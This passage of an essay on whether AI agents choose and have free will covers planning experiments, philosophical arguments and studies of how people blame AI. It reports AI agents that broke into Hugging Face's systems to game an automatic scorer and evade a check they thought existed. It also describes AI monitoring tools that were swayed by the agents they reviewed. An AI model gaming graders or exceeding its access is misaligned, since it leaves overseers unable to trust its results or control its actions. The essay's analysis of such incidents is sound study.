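These interventions provide better evidence than a conversation with the model could. They come close to directly testing List's two counterfactuals, since removing the representation of a word removed that ending, and adding a different representation produced a different ending. They also show that a language model can represent more than one candidate ending at once, and that it can use another candidate if the one it would otherwise have used is removed.

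But the experiment doesn't show whether the model compares the lines that different rhymes would produce. Two rhymes could be active together without any comparison, as two names might both come to mind when a person tries to remember someone. Models also differ in whether they plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues gave the same kind of poem to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, and found that it improvised. On programming tasks it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't. So the question of whether language models choose is probably too broad unless it is asked about a particular model doing a particular task.

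A simpler experiment is possible for an agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Researchers could have it compare a bus, a bicycle and a taxi, then change one fact, such as the fare, and see whether its decision changes as its reasoning implies. If the decision stayed the same whatever the written comparison concluded, the comparison would have no effect on it, like the scores on a phone that always books the bus.

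### Explaining agents by their motives

People who investigate serious incidents involving AI agents already explain them in terms of the agents' beliefs and goals. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators, whose findings appeared in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The break-in "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, more than a wish to steal the answers.

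This is an intentional explanation of the kind List describes. It is also contrastive, because it explains why the agents were after one thing and not another. The most telling detail is that the agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and put a great deal of work into getting round this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents' false belief can explain that work but the real scorer can't.

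The explanation might still be wrong. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools to analyse it. Hjalmar Wijk said these tools were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and were "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that the investigators weren't confident they would have noticed if their main tool had lied. An agent's written explanation of what it did is evidence about its motive, but people are often wrong about their own motives, and an agent may be too.

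The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and find out whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in counterfactual circumstances. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. An answer about training would explain where the motive came from without making it unreal, as a person's upbringing may explain why she wants to help others.

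### The objection that sampling is not choosing

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate step then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation isn't choice, though it may look like it, because randomness gives a system no authorship of what it does. Van Inwagen's thought experiment about replaying a decision supports this argument. If a language model chooses anything, it must be because of what happens before the random step.

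Keshet thinks nothing there amounts to choosing either. His main argument is about responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, which means that its thoughts are about something *for it*, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
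4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. So they aren't morally responsible.

He explains intrinsic intentionality using the example of a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. He argues that a language model is like the thermometer, since it learns statistical patterns in text and doesn't understand what the text means.

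He considers the compatibilist reply that free will needs only responsiveness to reasons, and answers that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But a model can be governed by both, since training may use correlations to build a mechanism that responds to reasons, just as evolution built one by keeping whatever happened to reproduce. We can find out whether training has done this only by changing the reasons and watching what the mechanism does. The rhyme experiment doesn't test whether a model responds to reasons, but it shows that describing a model as "statistical" leaves open what goes on inside it.

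Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn by predicting the next token in existing text and that sampling plays no part until after training, but this describes only the first stage. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. Such a model has learned partly from the results of what it did.

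His point about commitment is stronger. A model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking them in another, with no means of reconciling the two. Someone who did this wouldn't seem to hold either view. An agent can pursue a goal persistently for days and still have no lasting values that it would recognise as its own. Lacking such values is a good reason not to treat it as a party to a promise, but not a reason to deny that it compared two routes and took the shorter one.

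### Choosing without feeling, and without blame

List separates free will from consciousness, by which he means having experiences from a first-person point of view. He thinks a being could in principle meet all his conditions for free will without feeling anything, or have a constant stream of experiences without controlling any of them. The two go together in people, but he takes this to be a contingent fact about people and other animals.

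This is compatible with the planning account, but it affects how much we can learn by asking a system about its options. If a planner had the access to its own options that McCarthy described, its report that it could take either one would be evidence about how it works. But a language model was trained on many examples of people saying "I could have done otherwise", and it may produce the sentence for that reason, whether or not it has any access to options of its own. The sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model has a sense of open alternatives, let alone a conscious one.

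Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology have objected that List's conditions for free will are too easy to meet. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without a person intervening. Robust free will would also require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The two philosophers think this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, and they conclude that no current AI system has robust free will.

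People sometimes revise their deepest goals, and an agent that never could would be seriously limited. But the critics also object that a goal a developer wrote into a system doesn't originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. The woman in the café didn't originate her taste for coffee either. If that doesn't stop her from choosing, a goal's origin can't by itself stop a machine from choosing. The claim that revising goals requires feelings may be right, but it needs evidence about how revision works, which the meaning of "free will" can't provide.

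The critics also worry that companies may use List's conclusion to claim that an AI system made a decision and they didn't. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* calls this "algorithmic responsibility evasion". The worry is realistic, but a system's free will doesn't by itself excuse its developer. An employee chooses what to do at work, and her employer can still be liable for it. Martela compares an AI system to a dog that attacks a child. We may scold the dog and try to train it, but the owner should have trained it better or kept it away from children. He thinks the developer of a drone likewise "still carries the main responsibility".

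List would agree that an agent with free will needn't be responsible for anything. In his view, responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes the ability to think in moral terms. He finds it plausible that great apes have free will, though they largely lack this ability. Martela also says free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

Keshet argues that producing moral language isn't the same as treating a moral claim as binding, so a language model that can produce a competent moral argument hasn't necessarily surpassed the apes. The difference should show in behaviour. If an agent can explain why it would be wrong to break into another company's computers, but the explanation has no effect on whether it does so, then its moral reasoning plays no part in its deliberation.

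Even if an agent's moral reasoning guided its actions, it wouldn't follow that the agent deserves to suffer for a bad one. The idea that people deserve to suffer for bad actions is already controversial, and it is hard to say what would count as punishing a system that may feel nothing. Developers can correct an agent without settling the matter, by retraining it or taking away its access. If the agent chose a harmful plan because its training had rewarded similar plans, both its comparison of the options and the developer's training decisions helped cause the harm.

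## Whether the account changes how people judge machines

Someone who accepts the planning account and the parity argument has one less reason to deny that machines choose. But this will change her opinion of them only if her objection was determinism. She may instead object that machines feel nothing, or only carry out what somebody else wants.

### What people think of the AI systems they know

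Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 US adults to rate real AI systems alongside objects, animals, corporations and people. The AI systems got low to moderate scores for planning and self-control. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, scored highest among them, about the same as a chicken. The systems' scores for feeling were lower still, and participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

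Scores for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, were higher. A Tesla in its Full Self-Driving mode scored about as high as a chimpanzee, though lower than a corporation or an adult human. This score may overstate how much people see the car as a moral agent, because it averages ratings of how far the car would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome and how wrong it would be for the car to harm a person. Someone could rate the harm "very wrong" without thinking of the car as an agent at all. Still, *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, also found that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents, even when they don't credit them with consciousness or free will. People also assign some of the responsibility to users, programmers and manufacturers.

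How many people think AI systems are conscious depends heavily on the question. People more readily agree that a chatbot might have some faint inner life than that it can suffer. In one study, according to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, meaning there is "something it is like" to be ChatGPT. But Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient, defined as able to have positive and negative experiences.

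These opinions may also be changing. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that in a survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it was conscious. This may be because people who find it lifelike use it more, but contact probably has some effect too. In an experiment that Ladak and colleagues mention, people rated ChatGPT's agency and capacity to feel more highly after reading only three prompts and its answers.

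### Whom people blame when an AI does harm

A person's answers about free will in general may not predict well how she would judge a particular case. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacks into bank accounts after talking to a user. They varied how much of the plan came from the AI. Just over 50 people read each version and gave ratings from 0 to 100.

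| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The means: the user told it only to make money | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the means: it wanted influence, and money to get it | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI much more when it picked the method itself. Letting it pick the goal as well made no difference, although critics of List regard the ability to revise one's own goals as the mark of robust free will. When people explained their ratings of an AI that had picked the method, they often mentioned what it intended or could foresee (26% of answers) or its autonomy (20%). They still expected more of a human. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided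 to hack the banks, average blame for the hacker rose from about 74 to about 94.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, put similar questions in legal terms. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one where an AI system deletes a company's data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. In the data deletion case, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault and none to the company that deployed it, which the juror said "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

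How much blame the jurors assigned was only weakly correlated with how much they thought AI systems could plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions were about the AI systems people used every day, not the ones in the cases. Also, 66% of jurors gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, which leaves little variation in those ratings to correlate with blame. But the result does show that many people who blame an AI don't think it has feelings.

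### The robot that finds a wallet

Experiments about free will itself have mostly used imaginary robots. One of the best known is a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, which Nahmias and colleagues describe in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* Shepherd asked people to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. Some people read that these robots really feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, and others read that they do none of this. In the story, a robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. In both cases, people who read the first description tended to judge that Sal acted freely and deserved blame or praise, while those who read the second mostly didn't.

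This is weaker evidence than it looks that people think free will requires consciousness, because the second description also says that the robots "do not consciously deliberate about what to do". Someone who says Sal lacks free will may be responding to that phrase and not to the absence of pain or colour experiences. On the planning account, that would be sensible if they took the phrase to mean that Sal doesn't compare his options.

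Nahmias and colleagues didn't mention deliberation in their descriptions, and in their first study, with 324 students in the final sample, they didn't mention consciousness either. The students read about several robots that no one could tell apart from people without an X-ray. One yells when a car door closes on its hand. Another, Ryan, stands in a supermarket for a minute holding two boxes of cereal, then puts one back and buys the other. A comparison group read the same stories about humans.

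The students then rated statements such as that the robots can make choices, that they have the ability to do otherwise, and that what they do is up to them. The combined free-will score was far lower for the robots than for the humans, even though they behaved identically. The robots' average was still near the middle of the scale, so the students didn't flatly deny them free will.

Some students had read that the robots learn from experience, and others that programmers had supplied all the knowledge the robots would ever need. This made no detectable difference to any of the ratings. Perhaps the students didn't care, or perhaps, as Nahmias and colleagues suggest, people already think of robots as fully programmed and a few sentences can't change that.

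A second study, with 278 students, directly varied whether the robots were described as conscious. Half read that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, and half read that they only appear to. The first group attributed slightly more free will to the robots (p = .05, at the usual threshold for significance), but not significantly more moral responsibility. The description had no clear effect on how well people thought the robots could reason and reflect.

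Nahmias and colleagues then looked for what connected consciousness to free will. Students who read the "conscious" description thought the robots more capable of basic emotions, such as fear, and of the social emotions that P. F. Strawson emphasised, such as guilt and resentment. Once the analysis controlled for these two ratings, the description had no effect of its own on how much free will students attributed to the robots. The robots' perceived ability to experience sights, sounds and smells didn't explain the link. Nahmias and colleagues conclude that people expect a free agent to care about its actions and their outcomes, and that a robot without feelings can't care about anything.

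The study gives this idea limited support. The students were about twenty years old on average, they were judging hypothetical robots, and the main effect only just reached statistical significance. The analysis of emotions also assumes that people decide whether a robot has feelings before they decide whether it is free. But students who already thought of the robots as free might have been more willing to attribute guilt and pride to them. To settle the order, researchers would have to vary the emotions separately, for example by describing one robot that sees colours but never cares about anything and another that cares but can't see.

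Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked people more directly whether a self-driving car had "acted freely". They attributed free will to a human driver but not to the car. Only 25 people took part, and they could answer only yes or no, so the result adds very little.

People may care more about who is controlling a machine at the time than about who designed it. Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed 80 adults a video of a person working on a design with a robot called Robovie. Gary told half of them that Robovie produced its own behaviour and half that someone was operating it remotely. The first group saw Robovie as more of an agent, and for that reason gave it more credit for its ideas. In the experiment with the students, by contrast, it didn't matter whether a programmer had supplied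 everything the robot knew. The two experiments used different robots and asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the contrast resembles the one between the neuroscientists who press a button in Plum's brain and those who programmed him as a baby.

In another of Gary's studies, people easily distinguished being treated unfairly from experiencing unfairness. They said that leaving Robovie's name off an award could be unfair to it, but that Robovie couldn't experience unfairness.

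### Does determinism count against a machine?

If people refuse machines free will only because they think machines feel nothing, then an argument about determinism doesn't address their objection. Someone could accept the whole parity argument, agree that Ryan compared two cereals and could have bought the other, and still say that Ryan isn't free because he doesn't care which one he eats. The commuter's program has a number for the discomfort of rain, but it doesn't feel that discomfort. The planning account explains how the program uses the number to compare options, and was never meant to explain feeling.

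But determinism does also seem to matter to people. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. In one version, its mechanisms are deterministic, so that with exactly the same inputs it would behave in exactly the same way "again and again". In another version, it could behave differently each time. Two further versions left determinism out and varied whether the machine's makers could predict and steer what it did. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7 in the largest of their studies, which had 300 participants:

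| Statement about the machine | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Makers can predict and steer it | Makers can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| It deliberates and makes choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| Its beliefs and desires explain what it does | 2.54 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| It is morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| It is conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |

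People rated the deterministic machine lower than the indeterministic one on every measure. They were also less willing to say that it was conscious, although it is hard to see why a fixed output should prevent a machine from seeing red. So people may not separate objections about feeling from objections about determinism. Björnsson and Shepherd think the ideas of free choice, responsibility and consciousness are closely linked, so that evidence against one counts against the others.

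The parity argument therefore addresses something that people believe, but it is unclear how much it would change their judgments. Even without determinism, people rated the machine's free will below the midpoint of 4, so something else was also lowering the ratings. The phrase "again and again" may also have made people imagine a rigid machine that gives a stock response, and Björnsson and Shepherd suggest that the deterministic version may have seemed simplistic. The commuter's program is deterministic but not rigid in this way.

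A better test would first explain to half the participants that human brains may also be deterministic, and why a deterministic planner has to compare several options. All participants would then rate the machine and a human. If the planning account affects people as Yudkowsky hoped, the explanation should raise the machine's ratings. It might instead lower the human's, because participants who think determinism implies bypassing could apply that conclusion to humans too.

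### Explaining the parts can backfire

The planning account also has a disadvantage in changing minds because it describes a mechanism. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, argues that people who understand a system as a mechanism are unlikely to see it as an agent, especially if they meet the mechanism first. In John Searle's Chinese Room, for example, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions. Most readers feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Adleberg replies that they would be less sure if they had got to know the room through its conversation. How we describe a system doesn't change what it is, so an intuition that varies with the description is poor evidence.

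Adleberg draws partly on Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran's finding about chemical descriptions of the brain, and a description of the commuter's program could have a similar effect. A reader who first sees a table of scores may agree that determinism doesn't prevent choice and still feel that the program is only doing arithmetic.

The newest evidence on this is less clear than it first appears. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI that hacks bank accounts into a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. They report that when the user had asked only for money, this made the AI seem less of a cause, lowering its rating from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The tool that did the hacking scored 78.4, almost as much as the undivided AI. The user's rating as a cause changed more, falling from 50.9 to 25.0. So naming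 the machine's parts excused the user much more than it excused the part that did the hacking.

### Two expensive mistakes

Yudkowsky expected people to dismiss the idea of a machine that makes choices, and some do dismiss the dangers of AI on similar grounds. An article in Scientific American suggests that if consciousness in AI arises only through its relationship with people, then runaway superintelligence is "more science fiction than scientific forecast", and the real risks lie in human misuse. This assumes that a machine would have to be conscious to pursue anything independently. But a program that searches for ways to reach a goal can find a harmful one whether or not it feels anything. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, could explain it by the agents' beliefs and aims without deciding whether the agents were conscious. In two of Carro and Lagnado's three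 versions, the user never asked for anything illegal, so someone worried only about misuse, and looking for malicious users, would have missed the problem.

People can also make the opposite mistake, which List's critics fear, and emphasize a machine's agency so much that its developers escape blame. Ladak and colleagues warn of a serious risk if people come to see a chatbot or a self-driving car as a moral agent to the same degree as a corporation. People didn't see them that way at the time of the survey, in which even the Tesla scored lower than a corporation. But news coverage can encourage the mistake. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* goes further than Martela, whose work it reports, when it says that questions of moral responsibility "are shifting from developers to the AI itself".

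Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors reassign blame when none can be assigned to the machine. After the jurors had divided the fault, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide it again without the AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

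When jurors who had blamed the AI divided the fault again without it, they often moved part of its share to someone other than the company. In 73% of these cases, the victim, the user or both received noticeably more fault than before. If we count only increases beyond a proportional share, the figure is 27%. This matters to victims because courts commonly reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault. Some jurors may just have had second thoughts, which can't be ruled out because no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Even so, a company that persuades a jury to blame its software may pay less.

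Other experiments are more reassuring. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, people rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the theft. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI and mainly lowered those of the user. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. People evidently don't blame a machine's makers less just because they also blame the machine. But Carro and Lagnado told their participants exactly what the developer had done wrong, which a real victim may have no way to find out.

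Users can also lose something by crediting a machine with too much. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a paper on people who turn to AI for emotional support, warns that they may come to believe they are acting on what the AI has decided, when they are acting on their own interpretation of a simulated conversation. It adds that taking the AI for a moral agent may encourage blind trust. In *Working with an online artificial partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found experimentally that working with a machine lowered people's explicit sense of being the cause of what happened, though an implicit measure of that sense went up.

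Both mistakes are avoidable. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can give legal weight to an AI system's agency without making it a person, treating it as conscious or giving it moral standing, and that this keeps human beings responsible. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate how courts do this when an employee is at fault with *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case. The jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. If courts treated an AI system the same way, a juror could assign it 15% of the fault for a leaked manuscript and the company 40%, and the company would be responsible for 55%.
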